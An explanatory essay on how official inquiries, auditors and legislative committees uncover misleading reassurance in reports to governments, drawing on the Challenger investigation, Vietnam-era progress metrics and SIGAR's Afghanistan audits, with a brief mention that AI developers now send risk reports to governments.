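# How official inquiries and oversight detect misleading reassurance in reports to governments

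## What is misleading reassurance, and how does it enter official reports?

Governments and legislatures rarely see firsthand what they are responsible for. A minister does not inspect the bridges, and a parliament can follow a distant war, such as the one in Afghanistan, only through the people running it. They depend on reports, and the people best placed to write them usually have something to lose from an unfavorable one, such as a budget, a contract, a promotion, or the reputation of a project they believe in. Governments now depend on such reports for artificial intelligence too. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish reports on how dangerous their models are and send those reports to governments.

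A report gives misleading reassurance when it leaves its reader more confident than the evidence available to its author warranted. The author need not have lied, and no disaster need follow. An engineer who has evidence that a dam has a one-in-ten chance of failing misleads a minister by calling it safe, even if the dam stands for a century. If the engineer had reported the one-in-ten chance, the minister would not have been misled, even if the dam then failed. Evidence can be available to an author who has not read it, so a manager who leaves an inspection report unopened can still give misleading reassurance.

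Suppose a railway's inspectors test all 200 of its signals, 20 fail, and the operator then reports to the transport ministry. If the operator writes that every signal passed, that is a false statement. If it writes that 180 signals passed inspection this year and lets the ministry assume there are only 180, that is selective truth. If the chief executive has never seen the inspectors' sheets, has heard no complaints, and writes in good faith that the signalling is in good order, that is sincere optimism. All three reports give the ministry the same false impression, but a later investigator would have to prove something different in each case.

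### What an investigator has to prove, and who investigates

The investigator needs to establish what conditions were, what the author knew at the time, and what the author reported. Evidence for one of these is seldom evidence for another. Someone other than the author has to measure the conditions, for example by testing the signals again, recounting the patients, or examining the wreckage. To establish what the author knew, an investigator needs dated internal documents, the names on distribution lists, and testimony from people who were present. What the author reported can also be hard to establish, even when there is a written report, because much reassurance is given in briefings and telephone calls, and officials sometimes remember having reported things that appear nowhere in the file.

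A case with only part of this evidence is weak. If a new test finds 20 broken signals, the report was wrong, but the chief executive may have lied, chosen the words carefully or not known about the faults. An alarmed internal email proves that somebody had doubts, but those doubts may have been mistaken, and the report's author may never have seen them.

Legislative committees, public auditors, public inquiries and courts do most of the work of detecting misleading reassurance. Legislative committees can call officials and company executives to answer questions in public, and many can demand documents, but a committee whose majority supports the government may choose not to use these powers. Public auditors, including the US inspectors general, check government spending and performance independently of the department concerned. They generally have a standing right to read a department's files,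 so they can investigate before anything has gone wrong, but they can usually only recommend changes. A public inquiry is an investigation that a government or legislature sets up after a failure to establish what happened and report publicly. A statutory inquiry has legal power to compel documents and testimony. Courts can also compel evidence, convict people and award damages, but only in cases that somebody brings.

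The bodies overlap in what they investigate. After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission investigated, and the House Committee on Science and Technology ran its own investigation, which included a review of the commission's work.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The commission that investigated the accident, chaired by former Secretary of State William Rogers, documented in unusual detail how an organisation can have a warning and fail to pass it on.

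The evidence about the actual conditions was physical. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to a joint between the two lower segments of the right solid rocket motor, where the seals, rubber O-rings about a quarter of an inch thick, failed to hold back hot gas.

Since December 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", a label for a part with no back-up whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on several flights. One flight came back with erosion of a secondary ring, which meant that the primary one had failed. In July 1985, after that discovery, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint on later flights. He then waived it six times in a row.

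Before every flight NASA held a readiness review with four levels. At Level IV the contractors, including Morton Thiokol, which built the booster motors, certified in writing that their hardware was fit to fly. Level III consisted of project managers at the NASA centres, including Mulloy. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, was above them at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, was at the top, Level I. During the review for Challenger's last flight, neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers. The Rogers Commission read several inches of paper from the whole chain of reviews for that flight and found no mention of the O-ring problem.

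Mulloy testified otherwise. He said that he had told everyone and that the commission would find it in the review record. The commissioners checked, and the record for that flight did not mention it. Without the written record, they would have had to choose between one official's memory and another's.

On the evening before launch, with temperatures forecast to drop well below freezing overnight, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Marshall's managers challenged them. Thiokol asked for a few minutes off the line, during which a senior executive told the vice president for engineering to put on his management hat. The company then recommended launch. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, testified that he had decided not to take the matter up to Level II. Moore, Aldrich, the launch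 director and the director of Kennedy Space Center each told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### How a reporting chain loses bad news

A reporting chain is the series of levels through which information passes from the people who observe conditions to the government or legislature that receives the report. Much of that information can be lost without anyone behaving very badly. Suppose a warning has to get through four levels, and the manager at each level passes it on with probability 0.7. Although each manager forwards most warnings, only about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) reach the top. For 90% to arrive, each manager would have to pass on more than 97%.

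The same arithmetic bears on how much the reader at the top can learn from hearing nothing. Say there is a 30% chance that somebody at the bottom has a serious warning to give. If no warning arrives, that chance falls only to about 25%:

0.3 × 0.76 ÷ (0.3 × 0.76 + 0.7) ≈ 0.25

If the chain passed on nine warnings in ten, the same silence would lower the figure to 4%. A report without warnings is reassuring only to the extent that the chain reliably passes them on, and the reader at the top is usually the person least able to judge that.

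The calculation treats the levels as independent, but in practice they affect one another. A manager who softens a warning makes it easier for the next manager to drop it, and a very frightening warning may get through every level. At NASA, the O-ring warnings stopped mostly at Marshall rather than thinning out evenly on the way up. In the Rogers Commission's view, Marshall's management tended to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally.

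A second, independent reporting chain as unreliable as the first would raise a warning's chance of delivery from 24% to 42%. NASA did have other routes, but they failed for administrative reasons. A task force of Thiokol and Marshall engineers was testing the seals but did not report to Level II. NASA also kept a log of in-flight anomalies, which every project had to close out formally, but the booster project never logged O-ring erosion because it did not consider it an anomaly. Marshall and NASA headquarters reviewed the joint together in the summer of 1985 without going through Aldrich's office.

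The choice of indicator can also make bad news sound harmless by the time it reaches the top. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the commission's report, gives an example from the rules for certifying the shuttle's main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure, and NASA's engines had many cracked blades. Some people at NASA argued for counting only a completely fractured blade. By that definition no engine had ever failed, so a reader who saw only the number of failures would have seen zero. The argument had some basis, since cracks take time to grow and inspectors could replace cracked blades between flights, but it treated a question about flight safety as one about maintenance.

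Averages can mislead in a similar way. If nine sites score 95 and a tenth scores 20, the mean is 87.5, and nobody who reads only the mean will ask about the tenth site. NASA's engineers had fitted a curve to predict how deeply gas would erode an O-ring, but some measurements were twice the predicted value and others were half. Feynman pointed out that erosion twice as deep as predicted would therefore not have been unusual, which a reader given only the curve would not have known.

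NASA officials found reassurance in the erosion of the space shuttle's O-rings. Hot gas had eroded a ring only a third as deep as the cut that had made one fail in a test, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all. Engineers would not say a new bridge had a margin of safety if one of its beams cracked a third of the way through under the expected load.

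Incentives can also lead to misleading reassurance. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that NASA was cutting back its safety programmes while pressure for more flights grew (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Individual fear is harder to document, but Feynman (1987) gave a small example in a lecture about the investigation. When he telephoned the makers of a thermometer that had given odd readings on the launch pad, they stopped talking, evidently afraid of being blamed for the accident. He eventually got the explanation by making clear that NASA's staff had misused the instrument.

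Problems can go unreported even when nobody means to hide them. The workers who assembled the boosters at Kennedy had noticed all sorts of problems and had ideas for fixing them, but they had to report their observations in writing, and many did not know how to write a good memo. Doubts can also fade as successive reports repeat them. When Aldrich searched the old readiness reviews, he found one for flight 41-C that quantified the erosion and expressed some limited concern. A review early in 1985 only referred back to it, and later entries recorded only that erosion had happened again and was not of concern.

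### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman's appendix is best known for describing a disagreement over the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

The higher figure had more than one source. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges that ground control could use to destroy it if it were falling towards a city. He found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for early design errors and suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets, or perhaps a little better than 1 in 100 with special care in choosing and inspecting parts.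 He thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the day. These rates were per rocket, and the shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters.

Feynman asked people directly about the engines. In his 1987 lecture, he recalled telling Marshall that he wanted to talk to a few engineers without any managers present. The next morning he found engineers, managers and a 123-page presentation that staff had put together overnight. After two hours they had covered 20 pages, and he asked whether engineers and managers understood the engines differently, as they had the boosters. Judson Lovingood, a manager who had trained as an engineer, said of course not. Feynman then asked everyone to write down the probability that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail.

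The three engineers all wrote about 1 in 200, in various technical forms. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify the probability and described how NASA determined reliability. When Feynman pressed him for a number, Lovingood said 100 percent, then 100 percent minus epsilon (mathematicians' shorthand for a very small quantity). Feynman asked what epsilon was, and Lovingood said 1 in 100,000.

This simple method removed several of the filters that a reporting chain normally applies. Everyone answered the same question with a number before hearing anyone else's answer, so the engineers could not adjust their estimates to match their manager's, and the manager could not summarise the engineers' estimates for them.

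As a survey it was tiny, and the details differ between Feynman's two accounts. His appendix, which he wrote during the investigation, has the Marshall engineers at 1 in 300. It also contains estimates from outside that room:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
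| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers gave estimates much closer to those of NASA's management than to the independent consultant's, so the disagreement did not simply divide engineers from managers. This pattern fits an explanation based on incentives at least as well as one based on training. Feynman also made a rough estimate. In about 250,000 seconds of running, the engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that period and three in the second. He guessed that there would be one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance came to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting known but unsolved problems.

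Management had much less evidence for its figure. In a 1985 safety analysis for flights that would carry a plutonium power supply, NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The record of successful flights could not show which estimate was right, because both made a clean record likely. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle's 25th, and with a true risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row is 79%.

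The shuttle's eventual flight record supported the higher figures. Two of its 135 flights ended in the loss of the shuttle, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 on each flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million.

Feynman offered two explanations in the appendix. Management may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep the money coming, or it may have sincerely believed its figure, which would mean an almost incredible lack of communication with its own engineers. A year later he proposed a theory that combined elements of both. NASA had exaggerated to Congress how cheap the shuttle would be and how often it could fly. Its leaders then preferred not to hear from engineers who knew better, because they could be more "honest" with Congress if they did not know. Feynman warned that many people had told him this theory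 was wrong, and nothing he reported proves it. If the theory is right, it is harder to show what an author knew, since the leaders had arranged not to know. This is less of a problem for the definition of misleading reassurance, because the leaders could have asked the engineers for their evidence.

The shuttle's flight software is a useful comparison because the same agency was responsible for it. An independent group tested the developers' work adversarially, as a customer might, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. Feynman saw no gradual lowering of standards in the software work, though he noted that some managers wanted to cut back the tests because they kept succeeding. This is only one case, so it is limited evidence.

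The commission faced the problem of reassurance in its own report. Near the end of its work, Rogers proposed a tenth recommendation, which strongly recommended that the government and the nation continue to support NASA. The commissioners had never discussed it. Feynman thought it resembled a NASA briefing page he had seen early on, where one line described the lack of a good secondary seal as most critical and a later line stated that it was safe to continue flying. He threatened to take his name off the report, and they settled on a closing thought that merely "urges" such support.

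### Why readers cannot simply assume the worst

Under some conditions, a legislature could force authors to disclose bad news by treating anything missing from a report as bad news. Two economists worked out those conditions in 1981. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet or understate the number, but may not lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

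The same reasoning applies to a department that reports to a legislature. Suppose its programme has a true score from 1 (failing) to 5 (excellent), with each score equally likely, and the department can either publish that score or say nothing. If legislators took silence to mean an average programme, a 3, departments with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Silence would then come only from departments with a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a department with a 3 would publish too. That would leave 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a department with a 2 would also publish. Only a department with a 1 would stay silent, and legislators could infer its score from the silence. Economists call this unravelling.

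*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for what Milgrom called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to give a decision-maker. If the decision-maker is extremely sceptical, the interested party does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom acknowledged that this result requires the decision-maker to be able to detect concealment, and so in effect to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Grossman's buyers, likewise, know that the seller has counted the apples.

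Legislators often don't know this. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information whose release would not hurt their firm's earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes one of his scenarios, in which the sender may have no evidence, and one who has evidence can pretend to have none.

Go back to the department, and suppose there is an even chance that it never measured its programme at all. A silent department may now be an ignorant one, with an expected score of 3, or it may be hiding a 1 or a 2. Weighting these by how often they occur gives the legislators' best guess about a silent department:

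(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.6

A department with a 3 still publishes, since 3 is better than the 2.6 that legislators would infer from silence. Departments with a 1 or a 2 do better by keeping quiet, so the unravelling stops there. If the chance that a department is honestly ignorant is only one in ten, departments with a 2 publish but those with a 1 still keep quiet, and legislators take silence to mean about 1.7. Any chance of honest ignorance, however small, lets departments with the worst result gain by keeping quiet.

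The legislators in this example reason correctly, because 2.6 is the average score across all the silent departments. But when a silent department knows that its score is 1, its readers end up more confident than its evidence warrants, even though it wrote nothing false and they were not gullible. Moore was in a similar position in January 1986. Most shuttle components with no reported problems did in fact have none, and an official who assumed the worst about every one of them would never have launched anything.

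*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* also describes a trader who hides a run of poor early returns by presenting a shorter record. The reader does not know when the trading began, so cannot tell that anything is missing. A safety report's author could do the same by choosing the date from which to count tests or incidents. In the literature that *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) reviews, unravelling is also incomplete when disclosure is costly, because authors whose news falls below some threshold find disclosure not worth the expense.

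Readers' limited attention can also lead to selective reporting, even when lying is strictly banned and nobody doubts that the author is well informed. Milgrom considered a reader who can take in only a limited number of facts. If there are ten test results and room for three, there is an equilibrium in which the author always reports the best three. A fully rational reader allows for this and assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those reported. The limit is realistic because a summary for ministers has to leave most things out.

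This is one reason the power to read files matters so much to the bodies that check reports. A reader who has only the report cannot tell whether its author has no bad news or is withholding it. An auditor or inquiry that can see which tests the author ran, and who received the results, can often tell the difference, which makes scepticism about omissions effective again.

Real readers are less sceptical than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their guesses, and senders' expectations of how receivers would act were accurate on average. A legislature may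 wait years to learn whether a reassurance was sound, if it ever does, so its position is closer to that of the receivers who got no feedback.

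## How did legislatures learn that war reports were too optimistic?

During the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, the US Congress received years of figures that showed progress, and it eventually saw evidence that the figures were too optimistic. Some of that evidence came from Congress's own staff and from an auditor Congress had created. The rest came from newspapers, often years after the events.

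### Grading the hamlets of South Vietnam

The war in South Vietnam had no front line whose movement would show who was winning. The United States was trying to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control, an effort it called pacification. In January 1967, at the request of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, it began measuring the results with the Hamlet Evaluation System. Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, describes the system as a population database combined with monthly surveys, and notes that it was highly controversial even then.

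Every month, the American adviser in each district graded its hamlets from A to E on matters ranging from guerrilla attacks and local defences to clinics, schools and public works. Hamlets that the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, controlled outright had a separate category. Provincial staff reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon, where a computer combined each hamlet's grades with its population. Officials counted everyone in an A, B or C hamlet as "relatively secure", and by late 1967 they were saying publicly that about two-thirds of the population lived in such places.

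Averaging could hide danger, since a hamlet with frequent attacks, a good school and a new well might still get a C. The cut-off between C and D also mattered, because hamlets graded C or higher counted as relatively secure. In one sample of 106 hamlets, advisers had given about 1% an A, 43% a B, 40% a C and 17% a D, so 83% would count as relatively secure. If every adviser had graded one letter too generously, the true share would have been 44%.

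That sample comes from a field test the Army commissioned in 1967 to find out whether the grades were trustworthy. It hired an outside contractor, the Simulmatics Corporation, and *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reported the results. One team questioned advisers in 40 districts and promised them anonymity. In 28 of those districts, students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 residents and 66 hamlet officials about local conditions. The researchers turned the interviews into grades and compared them with the advisers' own. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of grades rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

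| Source compared with the adviser | All topics | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Residents | 0.07 | not calculated | not calculated |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was basically sound for the whole country and for areas down to the district, but that grades on particular topics were too unreliable for judging a single hamlet. Advisers were no more optimistic than the other sources about security, and perhaps slightly less so, but they were substantially more optimistic about development and more optimistic overall. The researchers found no sign that advisers inflated their grades over the course of a tour, and only one said he considered how his superior would receive them.

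The correlation of 0.53 between the advisers' grades and the hamlet chiefs' may look low for grades that the researchers called highly reliable. The researchers argued that the chiefs' grades also contained errors, which would lower the correlation even if the advisers were right. This argument is sound but limited. If advisers and hamlet chiefs made independent errors of the same size, a correlation of 0.53 between them would mean that each group's grades had a correlation of about 0.73 with actual conditions.

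However, their errors were probably not independent. Three-quarters of the advisers named the South Vietnamese district chief as a source, and 45% named village and hamlet chiefs. An adviser who copied a hamlet chief's opinion would agree with him perfectly even if the chief was wrong. The residents were a better check, although they knew too little about security for a separate comparison on it. Their overall grades came within one letter of the adviser's in 69% of hamlets, compared with 67% expected by chance. Where the gap was larger, the adviser was nearly always more optimistic.

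The interviewers also could not safely enter any hamlet graded E or held by the Viet Cong, so the field test could not check the grades there. Advisers who thought security in their district was low also tended to visit a smaller share of their hamlets. Seven of these 11 advisers visited fewer than 60%, compared with three of the 14 who thought security was high.

An adviser who stops visiting hamlets when they become dangerous will be most out of date just as conditions are getting worse. This weakens the system's best defence, which was that steady optimism does not distort a trend. If every adviser grades half a letter too high every month, the national figure will be too high but will still show whether conditions are improving. Pool and colleagues did recognise a related problem, that a grade could change because the adviser had learned something, even though nothing had happened in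 the hamlet. They proposed marking such changes with an asterisk. A revised system in 1970 went further by asking advisers mostly factual questions and having the grades assigned in Saigon.

The system still has defenders. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, argued that commanders in Afghanistan paid too much attention to enemy activity and should adopt something similar. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* analyzed the old hamlet data and found that killings of civilians depended on how much territory each side controlled, as existing theories predicted. But data that reveal patterns across thousands of hamlets can still be a poor basis for telling Congress that two-thirds of a country is secure.

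### The dispute over enemy numbers

The hamlet grades measured pacification. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) explains that the other main progress report, the enemy order of battle, estimated the size of the opposing forces. It measured the progress of attrition, the strategy of killing or capturing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. If the strategy was working, the estimate should have been falling.

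In 1967 the American military command in Saigon put enemy strength at a little under 300,000. Samuel Adams, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), had been reading captured documents and thought the real number was far higher, perhaps double. Much of the difference came from part-time village militias. The command argued that these were poorly armed, seldom left home and did not belong in a count of military forces. Adams replied that they laid many of the mines and traps that were killing and wounding Americans.

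Both positions were defensible, and a report that explained the disagreement would not have misled anyone. But the command also disliked the larger number because of how the press would interpret it. The command had been projecting success for months, and in August 1967 its deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, cabled Washington that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a total above 400,000, however it was explained. The CIA gave way in September, and the official estimate that November left the militias out of its total.

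As with NASA's cracked turbine blades, a choice of definition kept a troubling number out of the summary. Abrams's cable is unusually good evidence because it was written at the time and gives a motive, though it does not prove that he believed the smaller figure was wrong. Adams took his complaint to a House committee in 1975, eight years after the estimate. In 1982 the broadcaster CBS accused General William Westmoreland, who had led the command, of joining a conspiracy to understate the enemy's strength. Westmoreland sued for libel but dropped the case in 1985 before the jury decided it.

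### Tet, the Senate's own investigators and the Pentagon Papers

Westmoreland told an audience in Washington in November 1967 that the end of the war was coming into view. At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked more than 100 cities and towns, including Saigon. They suffered enormous losses and held almost none of what they took, but the offensive showed that they could assemble tens of thousands of fighters near supposedly secure towns without the population giving them away. In March, newspapers reported that the military wanted another 206,000 troops, which was hard to reconcile with what the public had heard in November.

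The Tet offensive provided evidence about the war that no official had selected. The hamlet grades fell in February, but they had given legislators little reason to expect an attack on that scale. The Army's field test had the same limitation. Its favourable verdict came in May 1968, but the interviews had begun the previous August, before the offensive.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then began sending its own staff to investigate. Its chairman, J. William Fulbright, gave the job to James Lowenstein and Richard Moose. President Richard Nixon was planning to train and equip South Vietnamese forces so that American troops could leave. The committee published the two men's findings in *Vietnam, December 1969* (1970). They wrote that the plans seemed to rest on "far more ambiguous, confusing and contradictory evidence" than official statements suggested, according to an obituary, Tifereth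 Israel's *James G. Lowenstein* (2023).

Two people could ask the same questions at several levels of the reporting chain and compare the answers with what the committee had heard in Washington, though they could not assess the whole country. They also found things that nobody had asked about. When committee staff visited about sixty days after the ceasefire of January 1973, they learned that the United States had rushed huge quantities of equipment into South Vietnam just before the ceasefire took effect, which the committee had not known.

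Such visits could not reveal what senior officials had privately believed. Much of that emerged in 1971, when the Pentagon Papers, a top-secret history of the war that McNamara had commissioned, were leaked. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that they ran to 7,000 pages in 47 volumes and drew only on internal documents, because McNamara had forbidden interviews. The memos and cables dated from the time of the decisions, so hindsight could not have coloured them.

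One of them was McNamara's report to President Lyndon Johnson after a visit to Vietnam in October 1966. He wrote that the military side had gone somewhat better than he expected, but that pacification had if anything gone backward and that he saw no reasonable way of ending the war soon. In public that month he stressed the military progress. This was a case of selective truth, because what he said matched the first part of his memo but his listeners had no way of knowing about the rest. The hamlet grading began three months later, partly in response to the problem he had described in private.

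Fulbright had asked the Defense Department for the study before it was leaked, but the department had refused. Once it was public, his committee's staff could use it as evidence. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972) reviewed the claims made for bombing North Vietnam and officials' shifting reasons for it, more than seven years after the sustained bombing began.

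### A permanent auditor for Afghanistan

Congress had an independent source of information on Afghanistan without having to wait for a leak. In 2008 it created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to audit and investigate American spending on rebuilding the country, which included training and paying the Afghan army and police. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) explains that, unlike most inspectors general, SIGAR did not belong to a single department. It could follow money across all of them, and no agency head could cancel its audits. It had to keep Congress informed about problems and report every quarter on how the money was being used.

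By September 2025, SIGAR had issued nearly 900 audits, inspections and other reports. It produced 68 quarterly reports, the last in July 2025, according to RFE/RL's *After Key Report On Afghanistan, State Department Says Taliban Was Keeping Aid*. They covered money and projects, and tracked whether the Afghan forces were growing, how many soldiers were deserting and how much of the country the government held.

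SIGAR got many of these figures from the military command whose work they measured, so the command could keep them from being published. In 2017 it classified the main figures on the strength, casualties and readiness of the Afghan forces. SIGAR could still give these to Congress in a secret annex, but members could not quote them in public debate and outside analysts could not check them. In 2019 the command stopped assessing which districts the government controlled, saying that the assessments were of little use to the commander. In the last published assessments, the government controlled, or had the greater influence in, just over half the districts.

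An auditor with clearance can still read a classified figure, but if a command stops measuring, neither the auditor nor the command knows what the figure would have been. There can be good reasons for either step. The Taliban could use accurate figures on Afghan casualties, and the district assessments rested partly on judgment. But the figures disappeared while the war was going badly, and John Sopko, who led SIGAR from 2012, did not think that was a coincidence. In January 2020 he told a House committee that the incentive was to show success, and "when there's too much failure, classify it or don't report it."

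### The Lessons Learned interviews

In 2014 Sopko's staff at SIGAR also began an $11 million project called Lessons Learned, to find out what had gone wrong in Afghanistan and how to avoid repeating it. Over the next four years they interviewed more than 600 people with direct experience of the war, mostly Americans, and promised anonymity to all but a few.

The people SIGAR interviewed were far blunter than the reports it based on their accounts. In a 2018 report, SIGAR concluded that a strategy for stabilising districts was "not properly tailored to the Afghan context". Douglas Lute, a general who had coordinated the war from the White House, said in his interview about the whole effort that "we didn't know what we were doing."

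The Washington Post asked for the interview records in August 2016 under the Freedom of Information Act, and SIGAR refused. The newspaper sued in October 2017 and again later. The first record it obtained was a ten-page interview with Michael Flynn, a former head of military intelligence in Afghanistan. The last batch arrived in August 2019, after other agencies had reviewed the documents and classified some passages that had never been secret. By then the Post had more than 2,000 pages of notes and transcripts from 428 interviews, and it published them that December as the Afghanistan Papers.

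SIGAR had named 62 of the interviewees and blacked out the names of the other 366, arguing that they were whistleblowers who might suffer for having spoken. The Post replied that they were participants in a research project, not whistleblowers, and that the public had a right to know which officials had criticised the war. It identified another 33 by comparing dates and other details. The promise of anonymity therefore kept most people's names private, but not what they had said.

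### Did officials lie?

The Post opened by claiming that senior officials had, throughout the war, made optimistic statements they knew to be false. Its most direct witness was Bob Crowley, an Army colonel who advised commanders on counterinsurgency in 2013 and 2014. He told SIGAR that "every data point was altered to present the best picture possible." An unnamed National Security Council official described constant pressure from the White House and the Pentagon for figures showing that the troop increase of 2009 to 2011 was working, and said that officials always manipulated the measures. They explained a rise in attacks by saying there were more targets, and when attacks kept increasing, they said the Taliban were desperate. John Garofano, who advised the Marines in Helmand province, recalled large colour-coded charts with caveats stating that the figures were not scientific.

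These people were in a position to know, and their accounts agree in several respects. But "altered" can mean changing a number, choosing a flattering one or describing one generously. None of the quoted statements includes both an original figure and the false one that replaced it, which an investigator would need to prove falsification.

In *There Was No "Secret War on the Truth" in Afghanistan* (2019), Jonathan Schroden, who had worked on assessments of the war since 2007, made the fullest case against the Post's charge of deliberate deceit. He noted that many interviewees were speaking years after they had left their jobs. He had conducted such interviews for SIGAR and given them himself, and he described them as a mixture of memory, opinion and catharsis. Officials who see in hindsight that they achieved little may have believed at the time that they were making progress. He argued that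 the Post would have needed policy memos and other records from the time, like those in the Pentagon Papers, to prove deliberate deceit.

Schroden also counted 17 people quoted in the Post's article about lying, and objected that the newspaper had not shown how common their view was in the rest of the material. That is a fair criticism of the word "throughout", since 17 quotations cannot establish how widespread a practice was. It is less damaging to the underlying allegation, because a few good witnesses can establish that the practice happened. Most interviewees had worked on roads, drugs, aid contracts and the like, and someone who never handled progress figures could not have reported that others were manipulating them.

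His own explanation was aggressive optimism. Washington kept changing its objectives, the military had a "can do" culture, and officials had to judge their own progress towards vague or unachievable goals. They therefore tended to report, sincerely, that they were making progress but that many challenges remained. Flynn's interview offers some support for this. He said that each commander arrived for six or nine months with a mission to protect the population and defeat the enemy, and left saying that he had accomplished it. Each of those reports may have been sincere, but together they would have led a reader to expect that the Taliban had already been defeated.

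The best evidence that officials' optimism was not sincere comes from documents written at the time, in 2006. In June Barry McCaffrey, a retired general who had just visited Afghanistan, reported an impressive Taliban comeback and warned of unpleasant surprises over the next two years. In August Marin Strmecki, an adviser to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, gave him a classified 40-page report that described enormous popular discontent with the Afghan government. In October Rumsfeld's speechwriters produced a paper with more than 50 encouraging facts, including that 19,000 Afghan women had been trained in poultry management and that average speeds on most roads had risen 300%. Rumsfeld called the paper excellent and asked how to use it, and his staff gave a version to reporters.

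Here, dated documents show both what a senior official knew and what his department then told the public. The facts the department gave may all have been true, so this is another case of selective truth, and a clear one, but it is only one episode in an 18-year war. Rumsfeld had already released some of the memos with his memoir in 2011.

The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service reviewed the dispute the following month. In *The Washington Post's "Afghanistan Papers" and U.S. Policy*, Thomas (2020) noted that most of the records were SIGAR's notes rather than transcripts, that the service could not verify them, and that at least four named interviewees had contested the views attributed to them. He also found views that the newspaper had generally left out, including those of officials who thought Afghanistan had made more progress in health and education than almost any comparable country.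 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he and many others had given honest assessments based on the facts they had at the time.

Milley and Defense Secretary Mark Esper both rejected the charge of deceit. Esper said nothing had been hidden, because journalists, members of Congress and SIGAR had been in Afghanistan for years. Sopko was less consistent. He told the Post that the documents showed "the American people have constantly been lied to", but then wrote to the newspaper that the history was not secret, because SIGAR had covered the same problems in seven Lessons Learned reports and more than 300 audits and other products.

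The failures were already public, which is a good answer to the charge of concealment but does not clear the officials who gave the reassurances. Suppose a general tells a committee that the campaign is making progress when the committee already has an audit describing Afghan units that exist only on paper. The audit makes it easier to catch him, but his statement may still be misleading.

The evidence now public supports the claim of misleading reassurance much better than the claim of pervasive, knowing lies, which remains unproven. Reassurance can mislead without being a lie. Commanders had access to intelligence and field reports that were gloomier than their public statements, and several insiders independently described a system that rewarded good news.

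### The collapse and SIGAR's last reports

The Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, within weeks of the final stage of the American withdrawal. Congress asked the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to explain why the Afghan forces had collapsed so quickly. In reports published in 2022 and 2023, SIGAR gave the most weight to the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors, which followed from the February 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban. Afghan forces had relied on American air support and on contractors to keep their own aircraft flying.

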